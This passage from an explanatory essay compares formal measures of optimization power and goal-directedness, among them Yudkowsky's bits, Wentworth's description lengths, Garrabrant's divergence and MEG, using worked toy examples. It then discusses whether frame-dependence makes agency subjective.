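Maximizing expected utility is therefore the same as minimizing the expected length of the description.

With α equal to 1, a ruined loaf takes 4.64 bits to describe, an edible one 1.64 and an excellent one 0.64. Replacing a ruined loaf with an excellent one saves 4 bits. If we double all the utilities, the same replacement saves 8 bits, although doubling doesn't change which gambles anyone would choose. Wentworth points out that each utility function has a family of codes, one for each α. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that the extra bits are just extra units of utility, so they don't provide a natural scale for optimization.

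Wentworth also splits the expected length into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[-\log_2 M(x)] = H(p) + D(p \,\|\, M)$$

H(p), the entropy of the actual outcomes, measures how unpredictable they are. D(p‖M) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average number of extra bits we use because the code was designed for M instead of p. On this view, an optimizer makes the world more predictable and more like the model M.

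The split between unpredictability and divergence also depends on the scale of the utilities. With the original utilities, the erratic baker's loaves take 1 bit more to describe on average than the careful baker's, and all of that difference comes from their unpredictability. Doubling the utilities raises the difference to 2 bits, half of which comes from the divergence.

One commenter on Wentworth's essay noticed that saved bits can differ greatly from how much a system narrows down the possible states. Suppose the world has 2<sup>100</sup> equally likely states, and someone dislikes a quarter of them, chosen at random. Avoiding those states narrows the possibilities from 100 bits to 99.58, so Yudkowsky's score is 0.42 bits. In Wentworth's code, moving from a disliked state to a liked one saves 1 bit if their utilities are 0 and 1, and 10 bits if they are 0 and 10.

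Another commenter asked about goals with no best outcome, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Utility can rise without limit, but a description can't be shorter than 0 bits. Wentworth replied that we can treat the total length as infinite and track only differences. If each paperclip adds 1 to utility, each still saves 1 bit. Only the savings are meaningful here, and we can make them as large as we like by changing α.

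### Six requirements

In 2023 Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, two researchers in agent foundations, asked whether any measure could use utilities without these problems. They considered a default distribution p, a distribution p<sub>a</sub> that results from an action, and a utility function u. They wanted the amount of optimization to meet six requirements:

1. Small changes in p, p<sub>a</sub> or u cause only small changes in the score.
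2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
3. Adding the same number to every utility doesn't change it either.
4. If the action leaves expected utility unchanged, the score is zero.
5. An action with higher expected utility has a higher score.
6. If someone chooses between two actions at random, the score is the average of the two actions' scores, weighted by their probabilities.

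They proved that any measure meeting all six is just the expected value of a rescaled utility function.

To see why, fix the baseline and the utilities. By the sixth requirement, an action's score is the average of the scores of its possible outcomes. We can call the score of outcome x f(x), so f is itself a utility function. By the fifth requirement, f ranks all gambles in the same order as u does. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem says that two utility functions can do this only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The fourth requirement then fixes the constant, because the baseline itself has to score zero. The result is

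$$\mathrm{OP}(p, p_a, u) = k(p,u)\left(\mathbb{E}_{p_a}[u] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[u]\right)$$

where k is a positive scaling factor. If we double the utilities, k has to halve. We also have to exclude constant utility functions. Otherwise we could shrink any utility function to zero without changing its score, and the first requirement would make every score zero.

For example, we can divide the gain in expected utility by the difference between the best and worst utilities. The careful baker then scores 0.17 and the erratic baker −0.08. This ranks the bakers correctly, but including a terrible loaf among the outcomes would move both scores closer to zero, even if that loaf were impossible.

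MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had hoped for a measure that would do for optimization what Shannon's theory did for information. Their seventh, informal requirement was that the measure be interesting and not weird, and a rescaled expected utility didn't seem very interesting to them. They didn't rule out a cleverly chosen k, but took the result as fairly strong evidence against finding one.

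The fifth requirement is open to question. One commenter imagined someone who wants to maximize their income and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, it gets the higher score under this requirement, even though the robbery may be much harder to carry out. The reply was that we may want to credit only useful optimization. That is reasonable, but then the score no longer measures how hard a result was to achieve, which was the original reason for comparing the result with a baseline.

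### The least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, who also works on agent foundations, suggested measuring how much we would have to disturb the baseline to do at least as well. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote his idea as

$$\mathrm{OP}^+(p, p_a, u) = \min_{q\,:\;\mathbb{E}_q[u] \,\geq\, \mathbb{E}_{p_a}[u]} D(p \,\|\, q)$$

This measure considers every distribution with at least as much expected utility as the action produces, and scores the action by the smallest divergence of any of them from the baseline. An action that changes the world a great deal therefore scores low if a small change would have achieved as much expected utility. If the action lowers expected utility, its score is minus the size of the smallest change needed to restore the baseline's expected utility.

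The careful baker's loaves have an average utility of 3. The smallest change to the novice's distribution that gives this average would leave 1/6 of the loaves ruined, 1/3 edible and 1/2 excellent. The careful baker's score is the divergence of this new distribution from the novice's, which is 0.14 bits. The erratic baker scores −0.02 bits.

Garrabrant's measure meets the first five requirements but not the sixth, about averages. Suppose, for example, that there are only two outcomes, equally likely under the baseline. Doing nothing scores 0 and guaranteeing the better outcome scores infinity. Someone who tosses a fair coin to choose between these options gets the better outcome three-quarters of the time. They score 0.21 bits, although the average of the two options' scores is infinite.

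The infinity depends on the direction of the divergence, which is another choice to make. If we use D(q‖p) instead, guaranteeing the better outcome scores 1 bit, the same as with Yudkowsky's formula, and tossing the coin scores 0.19 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel acknowledged that there are other ways to measure disturbance.

An imaginary outcome can also distort this measure. Suppose we add a miraculous loaf with a utility of 1,000 that the novice never bakes. We could then match the careful baker by giving this loaf a probability of less than 1 in 1,000, and the careful baker's score would fall below 0.001 bits. We can prevent this by restricting q to outcomes that are possible under the baseline, but then we need to know which outcomes those are.

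### Goals as predictions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how well a goal predicts what a system does. In its main example, a mouse has cheese on its left half the time and on its right half the time. If we think the mouse wants the cheese, we can predict that it will usually go toward the cheese. The better this prediction is than a random guess, the more goal-directed the mouse is.

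We don't know how competent the mouse is, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every average utility it could achieve. For each one, they find the policy with the highest entropy, which is the most random way of doing that well. These policies form a set Q<sub>u</sub>. For a single decision between N actions, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_u(\pi) = \max_{q \in Q_u} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log_2 q(d \mid s) - \log_2 \tfrac{1}{N}\right]$$

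where π is the mouse's actual policy, s is what it observes and d is what it does. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits, and one that always does so scores 1 bit. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

MEG adjusts the competence to fit the mouse, so doubling the utilities doesn't change the score. Suppose getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and not getting it has a utility of −1. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 1 bit, and it still scores 1 bit if we double the utilities. With the formula that MacDermott and colleagues consider for a fixed level of competence, its score would rise from 0.82 bits to 0.97. Multiplying the utilities by a negative number doesn't change the MEG score either, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, though MacDermott and colleagues say we could make its score negative.

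However, the measure depends on the list of actions. If we split "left" into "left slowly" and "left quickly", and the mouse is equally likely to use either, its score rises from 1 bit to 1.08. The score also depends on the baseline, which so far has been a mouse that picks actions uniformly at random. With the original two actions and a baseline mouse that goes left 90% of the time wherever the cheese is, the mouse that always gets the cheese would score 1.74 bits.

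When we don't know which utility function to test, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of utility functions for the one that gives the highest score. They tried this on an agent that crosses a small grid beside a cliff, with wind sometimes blowing it off course. As they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the best policy's score for the true reward fell, because more policies could do well. But the highest score in the class stayed high, because the agent went to the nearest goal squares and so fitted a utility function that rewarded only those.

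As with Shah's twitching robot, every deterministic policy gets the maximum MEG score if the class of utility functions is large enough and includes utilities over the system's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utilities over other variables, such as the agent's position. They describe MEG as the amount of evidence that the chosen variables provide for goal-directedness, so a low score may only mean that we chose the wrong variables.

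Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that if there is no cheese in the grid, wandering at random is as good a way to get it as any other. MEG gives every mouse a score of 0 in this case, but they argue that 0 is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed toward the cheese. This doesn't seem a serious problem, because the mouse's movements give no evidence of whether it wants cheese. They have a better case when they ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. We have to choose which of these to test before we can calculate a score.

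The example of two mice is also difficult. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing the other mouse. To tell which, we have to model what each mouse thinks the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical.

### Allowing for ability

A system may do badly because it lacks the ability, however strongly it pursues the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a system's performance with the best it could do given its abilities:

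$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{able}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

R is the system's total reward, R<sub>random</sub> is the reward from acting at random, and R<sub>able</sub> is the reward from making full use of its abilities.

In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement is slightly wrong. Suppose two randomly chosen blocks make a tower 15 cm tall on average, the model could average 17 cm given its measuring skill, and it averages 16.5 cm. Its score is 0.75 relative to the random baseline. If the baseline is instead a builder that measures each block once and averages 16 cm, the model scores 0.5.

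Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in early 2025. Most didn't make full use of their abilities. They took fewer measurements when finding a block's height was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

For a given level of ability, this score is a gain in expected reward over a baseline, multiplied by a scaling factor, which is exactly the form that the six requirements imply. The score is still informative because Everitt and colleagues worked out the scaling factor from separate tests of each model's abilities. Such measures can therefore be useful despite the 2023 result, which shows only that anything they add to expected utility has to come from the baseline and the scale.

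We can also compare a system with the best possible policy instead of a random one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that had to find its way through small mazes. Some mazes had two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up the key 67% of the time. Both routes were optimal, so counting optimal moves couldn't reveal this preference, and the researchers had to compare the mazes with otherwise identical ones without a key. The goal and the maze layout were the same in both versions, but the two measures moved in opposite directions: with the key, the share of optimal moves rose from 74.3% to 76.0%, while the share of successful runs fell from 75.5% to 71.4%. Both differences were small.

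### When the baseline changes

Now suppose the novice has a faulty oven and ruins 80% of loaves, with 10% edible and 10% excellent. The two bakers' loaves are the same as before. For Wentworth's measure, the table gives the number of bits each baker saves compared with the novice, with α = 1.

| Measure | Careful, working oven | Erratic, working oven | Careful, faulty oven | Erratic, faulty oven |
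|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 0.58 | 0.79 | 2.32 | 1.66 |
| Wentworth | 0.67 | −0.33 | 2.30 | 1.30 |
| Garrabrant | 0.14 | −0.02 | 1.19 | 0.38 |

By Yudkowsky's measure, the erratic baker scores higher than the careful baker with the first baseline and lower with the second. By Wentworth's and Garrabrant's measures, the careful baker scores higher with both. Changing the baseline can't reverse that order, because on these measures a higher expected utility always gives a higher score, and the bakers' expected utilities don't depend on the novice.

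Yudkowsky's measure never scores a worse outcome above a better one, whatever the baseline. If x ranks at least as high as y, then everything at least as good as x is also at least as good as y. The first set is therefore never more probable than the second, and x scores at least as high as y. An excellent loaf scores 1 bit more than an edible one with either oven. Another baseline can make the two scores equal but can't reverse their order. The bakers' order can change because their scores are averages, and the baseline affects the size of the gaps between outcomes.

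We can also limit how much a score changes. Suppose that for every outcome, neither of two baselines P and Q gives a probability more than c times the other's. Adding up the probabilities of all the outcomes at least as good as x gives

$$\frac{1}{c} \;\leq\; \frac{P(\{y : y \succeq x\})}{Q(\{y : y \succeq x\})} \;\leq\; c$$

and taking logarithms gives

$$|\mathrm{OP}_P(x) - \mathrm{OP}_Q(x)| \leq \log_2 c$$

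So if two observers never disagree about a probability by more than a factor of 2, their scores differ by at most 1 bit. For the two ovens, the factor c is 3.33, so the scores can differ by at most 1.74 bits, and the score of an excellent loaf differs by exactly that much.

The proof depends only on the probabilities of doing at least as well as each outcome, so we can sometimes limit how far apart the scores are even when single outcomes have very different probabilities under the two baselines. For someone who wants large cubes, uniform side lengths and uniform face areas never give scores more than 1 bit apart. There is no such limit for someone who wants small cubes, because the score based on area is always twice the score based on length.

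If the baseline links two tasks, we can't simply add their scores. Suppose each of two rooms has a 1 in 8 chance of being tidy without a robot, and the robot tidies both. If the chances are independent, the robot scores 3 + 3 = 6 bits. If a flatmate would have tidied either both rooms or neither, the chance that both would be tidy is still 1 in 8, and the robot scores only 3. In general, if A and B are the events of doing at least as well on each task, the joint score is

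$$\mathrm{OP}_A + \mathrm{OP}_B - \log_2 \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)\,P(B)}$$

The last term is zero only when A and B are independent under the baseline. It isn't enough that the robot cleans the two rooms separately.

### Reporting a measurement

The measures need different inputs, and different changes leave their scores unaltered.

| Measure | Ordering or utility | Baseline | States or actions | Unaltered by |
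|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Ordering | Probabilities of outcomes | Outcomes | Any change to utilities that keeps their order |
| Share of baseline utility | Utility | Probabilities of outcomes | Outcomes, including the worst | Rescaling utilities or adding a constant |
| Wentworth | Utility on a fixed scale | None for the code, a starting point for savings | Outcomes | Adding a constant |
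| All six requirements | Utility | Probabilities of outcomes | Outcomes | Rescaling or adding a constant |
| Garrabrant | Utility | Probabilities of outcomes | Outcomes, including which are possible | Rescaling or adding a constant |
| MEG (MacDermott and colleagues) | Utility, or a class of utilities | Uniformly random policy | Actions and target variables | Rescaling, even by a negative number, or adding a constant |
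| Everitt and colleagues | Reward | Uniformly random policy | Actions and relevant abilities | Rescaling or adding a constant |

Two recent papers on physical measures of intelligence also treat some of these choices as inputs. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) measures how much a system raises the probability of valid futures that would otherwise be rare. This measure applies only after we fix the level of description, the baseline, the test of validity and the resolution. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses *empowerment*, the most information that a system's actions could carry about its later state. A system that can choose freely among N distinguishable states has log<sub>2</sub> N bits of empowerment. If our thermometer can distinguish 8 of the temperatures a heater can set, the heater has 3 bits, but with a finer thermometer that can distinguish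 64, it has 6. The paper therefore requires researchers to report the coarse-graining and keep it the same for every system they compare.

Giving "optimizing power" a number also requires a formula. The general definition in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* requires that more power never lower the expected value of the target and that unlimited power bring it as close as possible to its maximum. Both conditions would still hold if we squared every value of the power, so we learn little from a power of 10 until we know which optimizer it refers to.

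When we report how much optimization we measured, we should state the measure, the ordering or utilities, the possible outcomes and how we grouped them, and the baseline and where it came from. We should also say whether the score is for one outcome or an average over many runs. If the measure uses policies, we should list the available actions. For the careful baker, we could write: "Edible loaves score 0.58 bits by Yudkowsky's formula when ruined loaves rank below edible ones and edible below excellent, and the baseline is a novice with a working oven who makes equal numbers of all three." If we left out the novice and the oven, a reader couldn't tell why another report gave the same loaves 2.32 bits.

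## Does dependence on a frame make optimization subjective?

A score in bits means little without its frame. Abel and colleagues define agency roughly as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. They similarly argue that we can measure agency only relative to a *reference frame*, and they call the choice of frame arbitrary. If they are right, the argument probably applies to optimization too, since that also involves steering outcomes toward a target.

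### Four conditions and four commitments

Abel and colleagues, drawing largely on a 2009 definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, say that a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that we can't check any of these conditions without first making some other commitment.

Drawing a boundary means deciding what belongs to the system. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person using a stick, which we could count as part of the person or of the surroundings. One might object that this choice only determines which system we mean, as when we weigh a traveller with or without a suitcase. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their argument doesn't rest on the boundary alone.

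We need a list of causal variables to decide whether a system is the source of its actions. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it doesn't seem to be acting, while a bird flapping its wings does, but both judgments depend on which causes we include.

The argument about goals starts from the triviality objection that we could attribute a goal even to a rock, such as convincing everyone that it is a rock. To separate meaningful goals from ones like this, we need a further principle, such as preferring goals that are simple or that help us predict what the system will do.

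Lastly, we have to say what counts as adapting. Suppose a controller always turns a heater on below 20 degrees and off above it. The controller adapts if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in its rule does.

This last argument seems the weakest, because the two observers agree about everything the controller does and just use "adapt" in different senses. Once we say which sense we mean, everyone should give the same answer.

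Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They don't give a mathematical definition of a frame or a formal proof that agency depends on one, and they leave open how to choose a frame. But they draw on earlier technical work with precise examples for the boundary and the source of action.

### Moving the boundary of a robot

Programs that learn to play video games often shrink each image of the screen before using it. We can treat the shrinking as part of the program or as part of the game. Jiang (2019) shows in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that the best possible policy can depend on which we choose.

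In an example adapted from Jiang, a robot picks one of two machines that toss coins and has to call heads or tails after the coin lands. The first machine's coin lands heads 60% of the time and the second's 90%. A camera takes a sharp picture of the coin, but a program shrinks the picture so much that the robot can't tell which side is up. The robot always picks the second machine and calls heads, so it wins 90% of the time.

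Whether the robot's behaviour is optimal depends on where we draw the boundary between the robot and its environment. If the shrinking program is part of the environment, no policy could do better. If it is part of the robot, the environment supplies a sharp picture, and the best policy reads the coin and wins every time.

Where we draw the boundary can also change a score in bits. Suppose we score the robot by the share of possible plans that do at least as well as its own. With the shrinking program outside the robot, a plan consists of a machine and a call. There are four such plans and the robot's is the best, so it scores 2 bits. With the program inside, a plan consists of a machine and a call for each side of the coin, which makes eight plans. Two of these always win, so the robot's plan comes third and scores 1.42 bits.

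The robot wins 90% of the time wherever we draw the boundary. Jiang notes that the expected reward of a fixed policy never depends on the boundary, because we can estimate it just by running the policy. Moving the boundary changes only the alternatives we compare the policy with.

Some boundaries are also better than others for a given purpose. Suppose we train the robot to copy an expert that can see the sharp pictures. The expert wins every time with either machine, so it has no reason to avoid the first one. If the expert picks the first machine and the robot copies it without being able to see the coin, the robot will win at most 60% of the time. Jiang shows that an expert's demonstrations can be useless to a learner that sees less than the expert.

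At the extreme, we could include every future random event in the environment's starting state. The best policy would then predict every coin toss correctly. This is a consistent way to draw the boundary, but no real robot could meet that standard.

Jiang responds to boundary dependence mainly by looking for results that avoid it. The paper proves a guarantee for one learning algorithm that holds wherever we draw the boundary, because the assumptions refer only to functions the learner can compute and to averages over data it could naturally collect.

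### Leaving variables out

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental test for agents. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe fails the test, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse on ice that can try to go left or right. A quarter of the time, it slips and goes the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse gets it 70% of the time if it tries to go right, compared with 30% if it tries to go left. If we put the cheese on the left 90% of the time and let the mouse learn about the change, it will start going left.

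Two further experiments identify the mouse's decision and its goal. If we make the mouse's position independent of its choice, the mouse no longer has a reason to respond to where the cheese is. This suggests it was choosing a direction for the sake of the consequences. If we instead make getting the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice. The mouse therefore cares about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

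The results depend on which variables we include. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

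These answers don't contradict each other. Somebody chose a blueprint to get a certain thermometer, and wanted that thermometer in order to get correct readings. In general, if we leave out a decision, the method treats the variables that the decision directly affects as decisions, and if we leave out a goal, it treats the variables that directly affect the goal as goals.

Abel and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from this work: one plausible set of variables may reveal an agent where another rules it out. The thermometer example doesn't show this, because all three models contain an agent. We could miss the designer by including only the blueprint and the amount of ink it uses. The designer presumably wouldn't change the design if the printer started using more ink, so the test would find no agent. But that model leaves out everything the designer was trying to achieve, so it gives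 us little reason to think there is no designer.

### From a necessary choice to an arbitrary one

Even if we have to choose a frame, we can have good reasons for choosing one over another. Kenton and colleagues say that we should be able to measure and change each variable, and that the variables should represent things we are concerned with. They also show that a model can be wrong, using the example of a learning system with an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring.

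A detailed model of an actor-critic system has two agents, an actor that optimizes for high ratings from the critic and a critic that optimizes for accurate predictions. A model with fewer variables has one agent, which optimizes for reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models as accurate. They reject a third model, which treats only the critic as an agent, because it wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward.

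Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that we might choose frames by how well they help us predict or explain. If that principle is defensible, the choice of frame isn't arbitrary. They can reply that choosing the principle is another commitment, but choosing between scientific theories also requires such a commitment, and we don't usually consider that choice arbitrary.

Their claims about the separate conditions also don't fully support their conclusion about agency. They claim that source of action depends on the frame in some cases and that adaptivity does in many, so some systems could still get the same verdict in every reasonable frame. A woman choosing her lunch, for example, probably meets all four conditions whichever reasonable frame we use.

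The result for a combination of conditions can also stay the same across frames when the result for each condition varies. Suppose a rock's rolling counts as its own action in one frame, but that frame has a strict test for adaptivity. Another frame has a strict test for action and a lenient one for adaptivity. The rock is not an agent in either frame. It would be an agent in a frame with lenient tests for every condition, so we would have to ask whether anyone had a good reason to use such a frame.

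### Converting between frames

Velocity depends on a frame, but few people would call it subjective. If a passenger walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour on a train going 100, her speed relative to the track is 105. Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert between velocities relative to the train and velocities relative to the track. Some quantities are the same in both frames. If another passenger walks forward at 3 kilometres an hour, the difference between the two passengers' velocities is 2 kilometres an hour relative to either the train or the track.

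Relabeling the states doesn't change any optimization score, as long as we translate the ordering and the baseline too. For example, we can describe cubes by their volumes instead of their side lengths and get the same scores.

We can sometimes convert scores between baselines too. For someone who wants large cubes, with sides of at most a foot, a score based on uniform side lengths converts to one based on uniform face areas:

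$$\mathrm{OP}_{\text{area}} = -\log_2\left(1 - \left(1 - 2^{-\mathrm{OP}_{\text{length}}}\right)^2\right)$$

For example, a score of 10 bits becomes almost exactly 9. The rule also works in reverse. The order of the outcomes stays the same, as does the difference between the two passengers' speeds. But the rule is more complicated than adding the speed of a train, and each new pair of baselines needs its own rule.

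Conversion can fail completely when we change the target. Suppose that under the baseline, half of all cars run and half pass inspection. A car that runs scores 1 bit for the first target. Its score for the second could be 1 bit or 0, and we have to inspect the car to find out. By contrast, we can convert the passenger's velocity from one frame to another without measuring it again.

This is a real disanalogy, but it doesn't make optimization subjective. If Anna is 10 centimetres taller than Ben, we can't work out from this how much taller she is than Carol, yet both differences are matters of fact. The lack of a conversion rule suggests instead that scores for different targets don't measure a single underlying quantity. Asking "How much does this factory optimize?" is then less like asking how fast a passenger is moving and more like asking how much taller Anna is without naming the person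 she is being compared with.

Physicists also prefer some frames to others. From a spinning carousel, the trees appear to circle us, and we have to introduce extra forces to explain their motion. Newton's laws take their simplest form in frames that aren't rotating or accelerating. If someone found a similar reason to prefer some targets and baselines, we could accept that optimization depends on a frame without treating all frames as equally good.

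### Interests, patterns and properties

One position is that the ordering should come from our interests. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* treats the utility function as external to both the agent and its environment, and uses it to define the designer's problem. The agent may or may not represent it. Two designers who want different things from a delivery robot can score it differently, like the driver and the scrap dealer with the Corolla. But neither can simply decide how well the robot meets their standard, and they have to find out by watching it deliver parcels.

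Dennett's position, which he called a mild realism, gives the observer less freedom, because a pattern has to help us predict the system, whatever we want from it. However, he allowed that two people might find different patterns in the same data and both predict successfully, with no further fact to settle which of them is right. The two descriptions of the thermostat, as controlling its sensor or the air, are an example, since each captures something real.

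*DiFrisco and Gawne response* defends a stronger realism, in which agency is a real property of living organisms. It compares agency to phase transitions, such as melting, which are real even though they arise from interactions between molecules. This is a good answer to the objection that agency can't be real if mechanisms produce it.

The comparison gives less support to the idea that agency is independent of a frame. When ice melts, its density, stiffness and the heat it absorbs all change at about the same temperature, so it hardly matters which we measure. Tests for goals don't agree so well. A thermostat passes Powers's test for controlling a variable, and Orseau, McGill and Legg treat it as a borderline agent. It isn't an agent on its own by Kenton and colleagues' test, because it wouldn't adapt if the heater started cooling the room. It becomes one if we include its designers, who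 would have built it differently had they known the heater would do that.

Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether an observer can help define an agent. One of them, *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, warns of an infinite regress if an external agent must define the boundary between a system and its environment, since that agent would need a boundary too. It instead explains agency by how a system initiates its own actions. The regress is a problem if a boundary exists only once somebody draws it, but not if we treat boundaries like frames for velocity, because a passenger moves relative to the track even when nobody has thought of measuring her speed.

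*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) accepts that its tests for agency depend on what we count as outside the system, how we group its states and how far ahead we look. It denies that this is "an arbitrary observer effect", because these choices specify the level of description, and it compares systems only when the choices match. Comparing systems under different choices is a common mistake, like comparing one passenger's speed relative to the train with another's relative to the track. Matching the choices prevents this mistake but doesn't determine which choices to make.

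*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) lists Abel and colleagues' paper alongside the work of Kenton and colleagues in the literature on AI agency. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) also cites it, and draws on research into how a simpler causal model can stand in for a more detailed one. That research studies when two descriptions of different detail agree, so it could help supply the formal definition of a frame that Abel and colleagues left for later.

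### Looking inside the system

We might avoid choosing a target and a baseline if we defined optimization by what happens inside a system instead of by its results. On this view, a system optimizes if it produces possible solutions, scores them against some objective and moves toward those that score higher. A chess program that searches through moves does this, but the rock in the pipe doesn't, however well it stops the water. Filan's liver doesn't either, although it helps him earn money by keeping him alive.

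We can apply this definition even when a system fails. A chess program that loses every game to a stronger opponent is still searching for good moves. The definition would also give us a reason to attribute one target to the program rather than another, because we could look for the objective in its code.

The main objection is that the definition seems to exclude evolution. Natural selection produces eyes and wings, but no part of it contains an objective or compares designs before trying them out. One could reply that mutations are the possible solutions and survival is their score. But if we describe births and deaths as steps in a search, we need to explain why we can't describe a ball rolling into a valley the same way. Deciding what a physical process computes also brings back the problems that Putnam and Searle raised.

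The definition also excludes some successful players. In the game with 21 stones, someone who always leaves a multiple of four wins every time without having to search or compare moves. By this definition she isn't optimizing while she plays, although whoever discovered the rule may have been.

Kenton and colleagues' test offers a compromise, because it depends on how a system would respond to changes and doesn't require the system to contain a search. Suppose the seeds on an island become harder, and the finches there tend to develop stronger beaks over many generations. If beaks stopped affecting what the birds could eat, selection for stronger beaks would disappear, so the beaks seem to change because of their effect on feeding. Evolution therefore plausibly passes the test, even though it has no written objective. But we have to apply the test to the population over many generations,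 since a single finch can't grow a different beak when the seeds change.
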